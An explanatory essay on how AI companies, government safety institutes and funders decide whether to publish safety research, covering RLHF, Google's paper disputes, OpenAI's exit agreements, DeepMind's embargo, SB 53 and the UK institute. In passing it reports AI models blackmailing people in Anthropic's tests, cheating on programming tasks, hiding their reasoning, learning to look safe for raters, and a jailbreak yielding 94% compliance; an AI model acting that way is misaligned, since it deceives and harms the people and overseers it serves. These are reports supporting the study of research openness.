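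In RLHF, a person looks at two of a model's outputs and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each output a score. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). With scores of 2 and 1, that chance is about 73%. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly. In 2017, researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

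Five years later OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Wasil and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT appeared to have accelerated AI development and increased the hype around it, and that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

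Critics in the AI safety community argued that RLHF had done more harm than good because it made language models profitable, which attracted money and competitors and left less time to solve the harder safety problems. They also argued that it hid those problems, because a model trained to please its raters may learn to look safe without being safe.

In January 2023, Christiano defended the work on RLHF. He argued that researchers needed to try this simple method before they could make much progress on harder ones, and that many more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use the same components. He thought the commercial effect was small, because companies could have got much of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that delay could have made later progress more sudden, once people discovered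 how much existing models could do.

OpenAI's results give each side some support. Training GPT-3 on answers written by people produced much of the improvement, which is consistent with Christiano's argument, but adding RLHF improved the model further. Nobody can say how much later a product as popular as ChatGPT would have appeared without RLHF.

Most of this dispute is about whether Christiano and colleagues should have developed RLHF, and the case against publishing it is weaker. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so both companies would have had the method even if the paper had stayed private. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Secrecy would mainly have affected everyone else, including smaller developers and the academics who later studied RLHF's faults, such as its tendency to teach models to flatter users.

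The later written policies might not have stopped publication either. Apollo's rule would have made the project secret at first, and Conjecture's probably would have too. But reviewers in 2017 would have been looking at simulated robots and Atari games, and to object to publication they would have had to foresee a chatbot five years away. Under FAR.AI's standard, which requires a clear safety harm, they would have had little reason to withhold the paper.

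## 2020 to 2026: researchers' right to publish inside AI companies

OpenAI or DeepMind could have stopped its staff from publishing the 2017 paper on RLHF, because an employee's research normally belongs to the employer. In Britain, the employer owns the copyright in anything an employee writes as part of the job unless they agree otherwise, and American law has a similar rule. Employment contracts usually also give the company its employees' inventions and require staff to keep its confidential information secret even after they leave.

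Researchers who resign can keep studying the same subject, because their former employer doesn't own their general skills. But they can't take code, data or unpublished results with them. If the employer never releases those results, they have to repeat the experiments, and only a few other companies have enough computing power to do that for the largest models.

Most universities let researchers keep the copyright in their academic papers, even though they employ those researchers and often own the patents on their inventions. Many universities also guarantee academic freedom in their rules or contracts. Companies rarely offer such a guarantee, and the American constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, not private employers.

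Company researchers have had to rely on promises rather than contracts for their freedom to publish. OpenAI said in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and Google said on its website in 2020 that its scientists had "substantial" freedom. An employer can withdraw general promises like these far more easily than it can break a contract.

### Google and its sensitive topics

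In 2020, Google added another stage of review for its scientists' papers, which it already checked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reports that Google told researchers on internal pages to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. These included bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.

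One affected paper was about aligning recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, with human values. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors had removed every reference to Google's products.

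The best-known dispute concerned a paper that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote with several colleagues on the risks of large language models. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces accounts by Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division.

Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline. The paper was then approved, and they submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. A team from several departments later found that it fell short of Google's standard, and the reviewers said it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Dean and another manager made the final decision.

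Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. After two months without feedback from those departments, her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. She was later told that her manager could read her a confidential document containing the criticism, but that she could not know who had written it.

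Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including that the company name everyone it had consulted. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she said she had asked to negotiate.

The two sides disagreed about the paper's quality and how Gebru left, but neither disputed Google's power to make her withdraw it. Journals often keep their reviewers anonymous too, but an author rejected by one journal can send the paper to another, an option a Google employee didn't have.

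Google still failed to suppress the paper. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that a version without Google's name on it appeared online in January 2021. Some of its authors had never worked for Google. A company has much less control over a paper like this than over one that depends on its unreleased models.

Dastin and Dave also obtained an email that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had sent to hundreds of colleagues. Carlini had helped show that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. He complained that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made him and his co-authors delete the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject, and that its lawyers had corrected legal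 terms the researchers had used inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers cut a word like "breach", but it doesn't explain well why they replaced "dangers".

In February 2021 Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised a questionnaire to help scientists through the process and said most papers would need no extra checks. In the same month it fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, for moving files outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and how Google had treated Gebru.

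### OpenAI's exit agreements

Google's disputes were about what employees could publish, but OpenAI's most serious restriction applied to people who had left. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, who saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She said it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

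In its paperwork, OpenAI told departing employees to sign within 60 days or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. When the practice became public soon afterwards, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He said that he hadn't known about the threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out, but Vox then found company documents with his signature that cast doubt on his claim not to have known.

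In May, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. CNBC reported that the company also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released past signatories from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

A ban on criticism can stop researchers from discussing even public information, whereas a duty of confidentiality covers only what the company has kept secret. A former employee who used OpenAI's own published reports to argue that its safety tests were weak would have revealed no secrets, but could still have broken the agreement. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether former staff were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed. OpenAI's change lifted the ban for most former staff but left their duty of confidentiality in place.

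Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 as the company disbanded his team, according to Fortune (2024). In a farewell post, he wrote that he had helped draft several versions of OpenAI's publication rules. He said it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him.

### DeepMind's embargo

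Carlini stayed at Google for four years after his complaint about the lawyers. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind because approval for papers had become considerably harder to get. He had published only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He believed research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and thought DeepMind's leaders disagreed. He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't judge the individual decisions.

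A month later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to passages reprinted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing its work on the transformer today. Google published that design in 2017, and most language models, including those of its rivals, are now based on it.

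According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Later articles mostly repeat those interviews, so they add little evidence. Carlini's account does add evidence, because he published it earlier and under his own name. Neither the newspaper's report nor Carlini's account establishes how often DeepMind treats safety research as "strategic". A paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests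 could count as strategic, since it concerns generative AI and a competitor could use it.

### OpenAI's economists and the disputes of 2026

In December 2025, Wired cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered in a memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also responsible for solving the problems it described, because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI said it had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

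The memo's aim is reasonable for a company, but it is a bad rule for deciding what to publish. An economist may be able to measure job losses years before anyone knows what to do about them, and governments need the figures to look for an answer. OpenAI had let the team publish some of its work, and Tom Cunningham's staff profile at METR, his new employer, mentions research he co-wrote on how people use ChatGPT. In 2026 OpenAI also invited outside economists to propose studies of AI's effects. Outsiders don't need permission from OpenAI as an employer to publish, though they may still depend on the company for data.

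By autumn 2026 the arguments had spread beyond the companies' own staff. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that leading researchers inside the companies were openly challenging their employers. Such people are hard to replace, which can give them more influence than their contracts do. Carlini had used this bargaining power to obtain assurances from Anthropic about his research before he joined. He admitted that he didn't know whether anyone else could get the same.

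### Who signs off, and on what grounds

Outsiders know more about Google's review procedure than about other companies' because disputes over it became public. In 2020, Google's reviewers could object to a paper over its scientific quality, disclosure of trade secrets, legal risk or damage to the company's reputation. In Gebru's case, research managers made the final decision.

Anthropic has said that it doesn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal information-hazard review. It has said little about who conducts that review or how many papers have failed it.

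*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, draws on conversations with two Anthropic researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams compared the value of a paper with the effort of writing it. The essay reports an impression that commercial drawbacks did count at Anthropic, though less than the benefits of publishing. If that is right, Anthropic considers commercial drawbacks that its public description leaves out.

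Carlini had a similar impression before he joined. He said that Anthropic treated safety as research to be shared and the training of its best models as product work to be kept private. That division is easy to apply to a study of how attackers trick chatbots, but not to a method like RLHF.

Accounts of OpenAI's approval procedure come mainly from people who worked there. A former policy researcher told the essay's author that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. This is consistent with Wired's report about the economists, although both accounts may describe the same part of the company.

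The non-profit FAR.AI has ruled out withholding papers for competitive reasons, but none of the three companies is known to have done the same. A company that made this commitment would also need to tell authors why it had withheld a paper, so that they could check whether it had kept to it.

### Four reasons for the same silence

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for delaying important safety work for commercial gain. It also lists more innocent reasons and suggests that they probably explain most of what companies leave unpublished. Its list comes down to four motives:

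- **Hazard.** A working method for getting past a released model's safeguards would help criminals. There is also a stranger danger. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a paper about how AI systems deceive people might teach later models to do it.
- **Competition.** Safer models are often more useful. A company that stops its model from cheating on programming tasks has a better product to sell, and may not want to tell its rivals how it did so. It may also expect stricter laws and hope to be the first to comply.
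- **Reputation.** A paper about an unsolved danger can bring bad publicity. A company may also want to hide a safety technique that works but costs too much, so that nobody can ask why it doesn't use it.
- **Effort.** A good paper takes weeks to write. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements, which researchers may not think worth a paper.

A reader objected that the competitive motive to hide research should be weak for the worst risks. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but a disaster that threatened everyone would hit them whichever company they bought from, so they have little reason to prefer a supplier that makes such a disaster slightly less likely. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that secretly used a customer's computers for its own purposes would run up a bill, and its behaviour might also be a sign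 of something worse. The objection does narrow the claim, because companies have more reason to hide methods that make products reliable than to hide research on remote catastrophes.

Another reader pointed out that when Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, many news articles attacked Claude. Other companies will have noticed, and may have decided to withhold similar results.

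How a company withholds research can indicate its motive. A fixed six-month embargo fits concern about competition better than concern about safety, since delay alone rarely makes a dangerous method safe. Replacing "dangers" with "risks" in a paper protects the company's reputation or reduces its legal exposure, but would not stop a criminal from using the research. A company worried mainly about misuse could still send the full result to a rival's safety team, while one worried about competition would not.

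In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in April 2025, people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors rather than something to share for the public good. This shows that competition is a realistic motive for withholding safety research. But buyers of self-driving cars already demand safety, and regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road. AI companies have faced less of this pressure, so they may have gained less by keeping safety methods secret.

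### What staff say, and what nobody has counted

The essay's accounts from OpenAI describe different kinds of safety work. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. He was writing mainly about practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to manipulate a model. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The two accounts seem to conflict, but both could be right if OpenAI publishes its research on long-term dangers and keeps its everyday defences private.

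The disagreement about pressure is harder to resolve. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao said he had not felt pressure, but that he might be unusually good at ignoring it and an average colleague might have a different experience. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people until OpenAI closed it in May 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

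These accounts establish that companies keep some safety research private and that some staff have felt pressure not to publish. They can't show how much research is withheld or whether the share is growing. The author spoke to only a handful of people across three large companies, and none of them saw every project. The author was also limited to people they could reach. People who left unhappy may be more willing to talk, while those who stayed may be more contented or more careful.

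Outsiders can count the papers a company publishes but not the projects its researchers finish, so the count alone doesn't show whether the company is publishing a larger or smaller share of its research. Suppose a company publishes 40 safety papers one year and 30 the next. If its researchers finished 50 projects each year, the published share fell from 80% to 60%. If they finished 45 and then 32, the share rose from 89% to 94%.

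The available figures do not show how much research companies withheld. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, out of more than 1,000 projects. This shows that Google allowed a lot of such research, but not how much it stopped or rewrote. According to Sifted, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. A lower share after the embargo might only mean that other laboratories had improved, and a count of highly cited papers would miss most safety research.

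*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes tracking how many safety papers each company publishes compared with its other papers. If the number of safety papers fell while the number of other papers held steady, a general shortage of writing time would be an unlikely explanation, though the company might have moved staff away from safety. Publication counts would not show how many finished projects were withheld, so the essay also suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then publish the number of finished projects, the number released and the reasons for each refusal, without describing the results.

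### Telling rivals without telling everyone

A company can also share a result with its competitors without publishing it. The leading American AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Forum to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities of the most advanced AI.

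This arrangement suits a result that is dangerous to publish but useful to other developers. It also lets a company avoid the bad publicity of announcing a problem. But the published description covers warnings and doesn't appear to cover remedies. A company could tell its rivals that models had learned to hide their reasoning, but keep secret the training method that had stopped its own model from doing so. The full agreement is private, and outsiders don't know whether anyone can enforce it. When a reader asked about the Forum's staff, budget and results, the essay's author conceded having recommended it without enough independent evidence that it worked.

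Researchers still share some unpublished work. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps laboratories in the same city more than those in China. University researchers who don't hear this news have to guess what the companies already know, and may repeat the companies' work or avoid an obvious question because they assume someone has answered it.

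Competition law may also discourage companies from cooperating, because regulators are suspicious when rivals coordinate. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Many people suspected the companies had other motives. Publishing a safety method for everyone raises fewer of these concerns, because no rival gets it on special terms.

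### What whistleblower laws protect

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements led to a campaign for stronger legal protection. In June 2024 a group including current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks, despite confidentiality agreements. The next month, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from raising concerns with the authorities, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). In August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions, and how many employees had asked for permission to speak to federal officials.

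SB 53, a law California passed in September 2025, explicitly protects some workers at companies that train the largest AI models. Since it took effect in January 2026, these companies may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. They also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The largest companies must give employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

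The protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an economist or a researcher who makes models faster would probably fall outside it. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The 2024 campaigners had also wanted the right to warn the public.

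These limits make sense for a law about emergencies. An official who receives a confidential report can investigate without revealing the company's secrets to competitors or a dangerous method to criminals. But a scientific paper is useful because anyone can read it, including rivals, and most papers don't reveal a danger or a crime. Grassley's proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection nationwide, but it too is about reporting dangers and violations.

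SB 53 gives safety researchers at Californian companies no right to publish research that their employer withholds. If a researcher found a training method that makes models cheat a third less often, for example, the company could refuse to publish it because competitors would benefit. If the same researcher found that the company's new model could help someone kill thousands of people, and that managers were ignoring the evidence, the law would protect a report to the attorney general but not posting the evidence on arXiv.

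## 2023 to 2026: government safety institutes and public funders

Government safety institutes sell nothing, so they have no revenue to protect when they decide what to publish, but they hold other organisations' confidential information. The UK's institute, founded in November 2023, tests companies' models before release and works closely with the country's security agencies.

### Two statements by one institute

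The British government presented its plans for the institute to Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers wrote that the institute would "make its work available to the world". Later in the paper they narrowed this promise, saying that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with officials, companies, other countries and the public, and would pass test results to other governments where it could do so safely, securely and appropriately. They didn't define "appropriately" or say who would judge.

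*Our Research Agenda*, a later document from the AI Security Institute, is blunter. It says that because the work is sensitive, the institute's staff "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". Test writers often keep their methods private, but keeping objectives private goes further, because outsiders who don't know which questions the institute is studying can't notice when an answer is never published.

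The agenda is much more open about some subjects than others. It describes more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills and a set of 50 tasks for checking whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The part on crime includes a sample test question about how to embezzle from a company without getting caught. Dual-use science, which concerns AI systems that are good at scientific work and could help someone misuse it, is one of six priority areas, but it gets only one line and a footnote saying that the document will not cover the details. Being strict here is sensible because a list of the steps in making a pathogen that AI can now help with would be what Bostrom called a data hazard, whereas a dishonest accountant would learn nothing new from the embezzlement question.

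### Where the secrecy comes from

Ministers argued in the founding paper that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and a list of those steps would also help someone build the weapon. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that mapping the routes from an AI capability to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about those routes and the people who might use them. Some of this information is likely to be classified, and the institute's scientists can't declassify it themselves.

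Companies' secrets also limit what the AI Security Institute can publish. The institute gets companies' models before the public does, along with what it calls "privileged access to their development approaches". In early 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. A restriction on proprietary information, like a company's internal review, can protect commercial secrets as well as the public.

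The institute also said it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. If 100 questions from a 600-question test leaked into the training data of a model that had scored 60%, and the model then got all of those right and still 60% of the rest, its score would rise to 67% without it becoming more capable. The risk of such leaks is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker one for hiding how the testers chose them.

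On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it towards subjects that are harder to publish on. But the institute had said a year earlier that it would keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results, so the change probably affected its mix of topics more than its publication rules.

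### Who can approve a release

The institute is part of a government department, and the Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority. The duty continues after they leave, as it does for company employees under their confidentiality clauses. If the information concerns defence, security or intelligence, a damaging leak can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Scientists at the institute therefore need permission to publish. Managers can normally give it, but they act on behalf of a minister, who could in principle overrule them. The founding paper doesn't name anyone who signs off research.

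The department responsible for the AI Security Institute has also changed. In June 2026 the institute still described itself as part of DSIT, but by November the government listed it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. On 29 November the institute wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Ministers can decide whether the public sees advice that the institute gives them in private.

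Companies also have influence over what the institute publishes. According to Fortune (2025), the institute tests models from Google DeepMind and other laboratories under voluntary agreements. Their terms are not generally public. The founding paper said only that the government would seek access so that staff could test the models "and share the results, as appropriate". Even without a written veto, a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model, and that possibility could make the institute careful about what it publishes.

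In December 2025 the institute expanded its work with Google DeepMind from testing the company's models to joint research. Google DeepMind (2025) offered to share its private models, data and ideas, and planned joint reports and publications. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the first subjects as ways of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and AI's effects on the economy.

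Fortune asked whether the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute and that the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. This promise depends on goodwill. Computer Weekly describes the wider agreement between DeepMind and the government as not legally binding, and it is unclear whether DeepMind's internal review of papers, which includes a six-month embargo on some subjects, applies to joint work.

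The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information from a British public body, though not from a private company, and appeal if the body refuses. The Act has exemptions for national security, information received in confidence, commercial interests, and ongoing research that the body intends to publish. These exemptions probably cover most of what the institute withholds. A request is more likely to reveal how the institute approves papers than what its biology questions are.

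### What the public gets

The institute has been most open with its software. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, a program that gives tasks to an AI model, lets the model use tools such as a web browser, and grades the results. Anyone can use Inspect and build on it. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of the software behind its tests. A university can now run tests in much the same way as the institute, but it has to write its own questions. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, relied on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, so readers could not check the quality of the questions. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces part of the announcement, records that several models answered them about as well as people with PhD-level training.

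Readers also had to guess which models the institute had tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) notes that the institute called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the models were publicly available, so the colour names weren't protecting an unreleased product. The names stopped customers from comparing companies and spared the companies embarrassment.

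The institute has since published results for named models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison helps anyone estimating how long a dangerous capability will stay behind a company's safeguards, and it gives attackers little, since they can already download the models and try them.

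The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across tests it had been running since November 2023. The UK government says the institute's findings also feed into its regular dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries, so these groups did not have to wait for the report. In effect, the institute practises tiered disclosure, in which much of what it withholds from the public still reaches people who can act on it.

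The institute published its study of political persuasion in the journal *Science* even though the findings had obvious misuses. The study tested 19 language models on more than 700 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Propagandists could use these results to choose techniques, while governments and voters could learn from them to be more suspicious of very persuasive chatbots. It seems unlikely that the institute would have published an equally practical account of how to make a model better at helping with dangerous biology.

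### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It too depends on voluntary agreements, and it signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American institute followed its parent agency's long-standing practice of writing standards in public. In 2024, for example, it released draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and invited anyone to comment before it revised the text. Documents written by federal employees have no copyright protection inside the United States, so the institute's work is also easy to reuse. The British government keeps its copyright, but it normally lets people reuse what it posts on its main website if they credit the source. Both countries'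 terms for reuse therefore come close to the 2002 definition of open access.

The American centre's choice of results to publicise has been more political. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The commerce secretary used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. The figures may well be right, but a government has an interest in publishing unflattering results about a rival's products and may be slower to publish them about its own country's. Outsiders can't check for this bias in either country without a list of all the tests each institute has completed.

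Governments also exchange findings privately. Under a May 2026 agreement, Australia plans to share information with Britain about new AI capabilities and risks, although its own institute was still being set up when the agreement was made (Australian Government, 2026).

### What funders require

Public funders in the three countries that dominate English-language AI safety research have moved towards immediate free access. In the United Kingdom, UKRI already requires it for the articles it funds. In the United States, an August 2022 White House memorandum gave federal agencies until the end of 2025 to stop allowing a twelve-month delay, and told them to make the data behind the articles available too. In Canada, the 2015 policy of the three main federal research agencies allowed a year's delay and covered only journal articles, which left out machine learning's many conference papers. In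 2021 the agencies announced plans to require immediate access.

The American and Canadian rules, like UKRI's, apply only once researchers publish. The individual grant agreement determines whether a funder can block a paper's publication.

### The Alignment Project's answer

The largest test of this in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund the UK institute launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities, investors, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave $7.5 million and said it wanted to support independent research outside the leading laboratories.

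At least one applicant was worried by the number of backers and asked at a webinar in August 2025 whether papers would need anyone's approval. The organisers replied in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funding source and the type of project. Standard grant reporting rules would generally apply, but projects backed by venture capital might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information. They told applicants to check any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Another applicant asked how the project would make its results publicly accessible. According to the published answer, the organisers gave no specific measures.

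This left applicants to plan their research without knowing whether they could publish it. The selection criteria did little to clarify this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks how applicants will disseminate their findings, share them with important stakeholders "and/or" apply them in practice, so a team could meet the criterion by briefing a few companies in private.

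The standard agreement for projects that DSIT funds is more reassuring because it doesn't require the department to approve papers, though it doesn't require open access either. Researchers own their results and can spend grant money on publishing them. They must acknowledge the funding, use the department's logo in publicity, and give the department a permanent licence to reproduce and publish the material in support of other projects. If a team finished a report but didn't publish it, DSIT could use that licence to release it.

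Two other parts of the agreement could make a researcher hesitate:

- **Confidentiality.** Recipients may not disclose confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. The definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop during the project. Results belong to the recipient, so this shouldn't prevent an ordinary paper, but it could cause an argument about an idea that came from the institute scientist assigned to the team.
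- **Termination.** Either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice and without giving a reason. The department can also demand its money back if a recipient's employee brings it into disrepute. It would be hard to justify using this against a fair scientific paper, but a university's lawyers might notice the clause before its scientists did.

The agreement applies only to DSIT's own grants, and other members of the coalition may use different terms. An applicant funded by a company or an investor could therefore face a publication limit that others in the same programme don't. By comparison, Google.org's conditions for its multi-agent safety grants are strict, but applicants can read them before applying, and the conditions encourage researchers to release their work.

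The organisers had advertised £15 million for the first round, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that they awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. In March, Cummings (2026) wrote that a second round would probably open that summer. By August the institute had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute therefore had no new round in which it might have replaced the case-by-case answer with a rule. The best evidence about the policy will come from the funded teams, if they report which results a funder asked them to hold back.

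### Why American universities refuse a veto

The uncertainty is especially awkward for American universities, because agreeing to let a sponsor block publication can change how the law treats their research. The reason goes back to the early 1980s, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning military technology from American universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage, and that the country would do better to protect a few important secrets well than to restrict science broadly.

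President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and says it should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, the government should classify it. If the government doesn't classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except as statutes allow.

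US export rules contain a matching exemption for information that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The rules require a licence to send certain technology abroad, and they may also treat explaining a controlled technique to a foreign student in the United States as an export to the student's country. If a university gives a sponsor the right to forbid publication, it loses the exemption for as long as the restriction lasts. It might then have to check the nationality of everyone in the laboratory and apply for licences before some of them could join the project.

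Universities avoid this by offering sponsors a short review. Researchers typically send the sponsor a draft 30 to 60 days before submitting it. The sponsor can ask them to remove confidential information that it supplied, or to wait a little longer while someone files a patent application. It can comment on the conclusions but can't change them or stop the paper. The regulations allow this kind of review, so the university keeps its exemption.

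Companies have much more control over papers from their own laboratories than over university research they sponsor. Google's managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper, but most American universities would not let Google do this as a sponsor. If a funder in the Alignment Project had insisted on approving papers, some American universities might have had to turn the money down.

Most AI safety research probably carries less legal risk than the contract language implies. Many machine-learning methods are not on the lists of tightly controlled technologies, and researchers can share them with people from most countries without a licence. The rule matters more for work on advanced chips, cryptography or weapons. Universities still tend to use the same contract language for everyone because it is simpler than asking lawyers to classify each project and also protects academic freedom.

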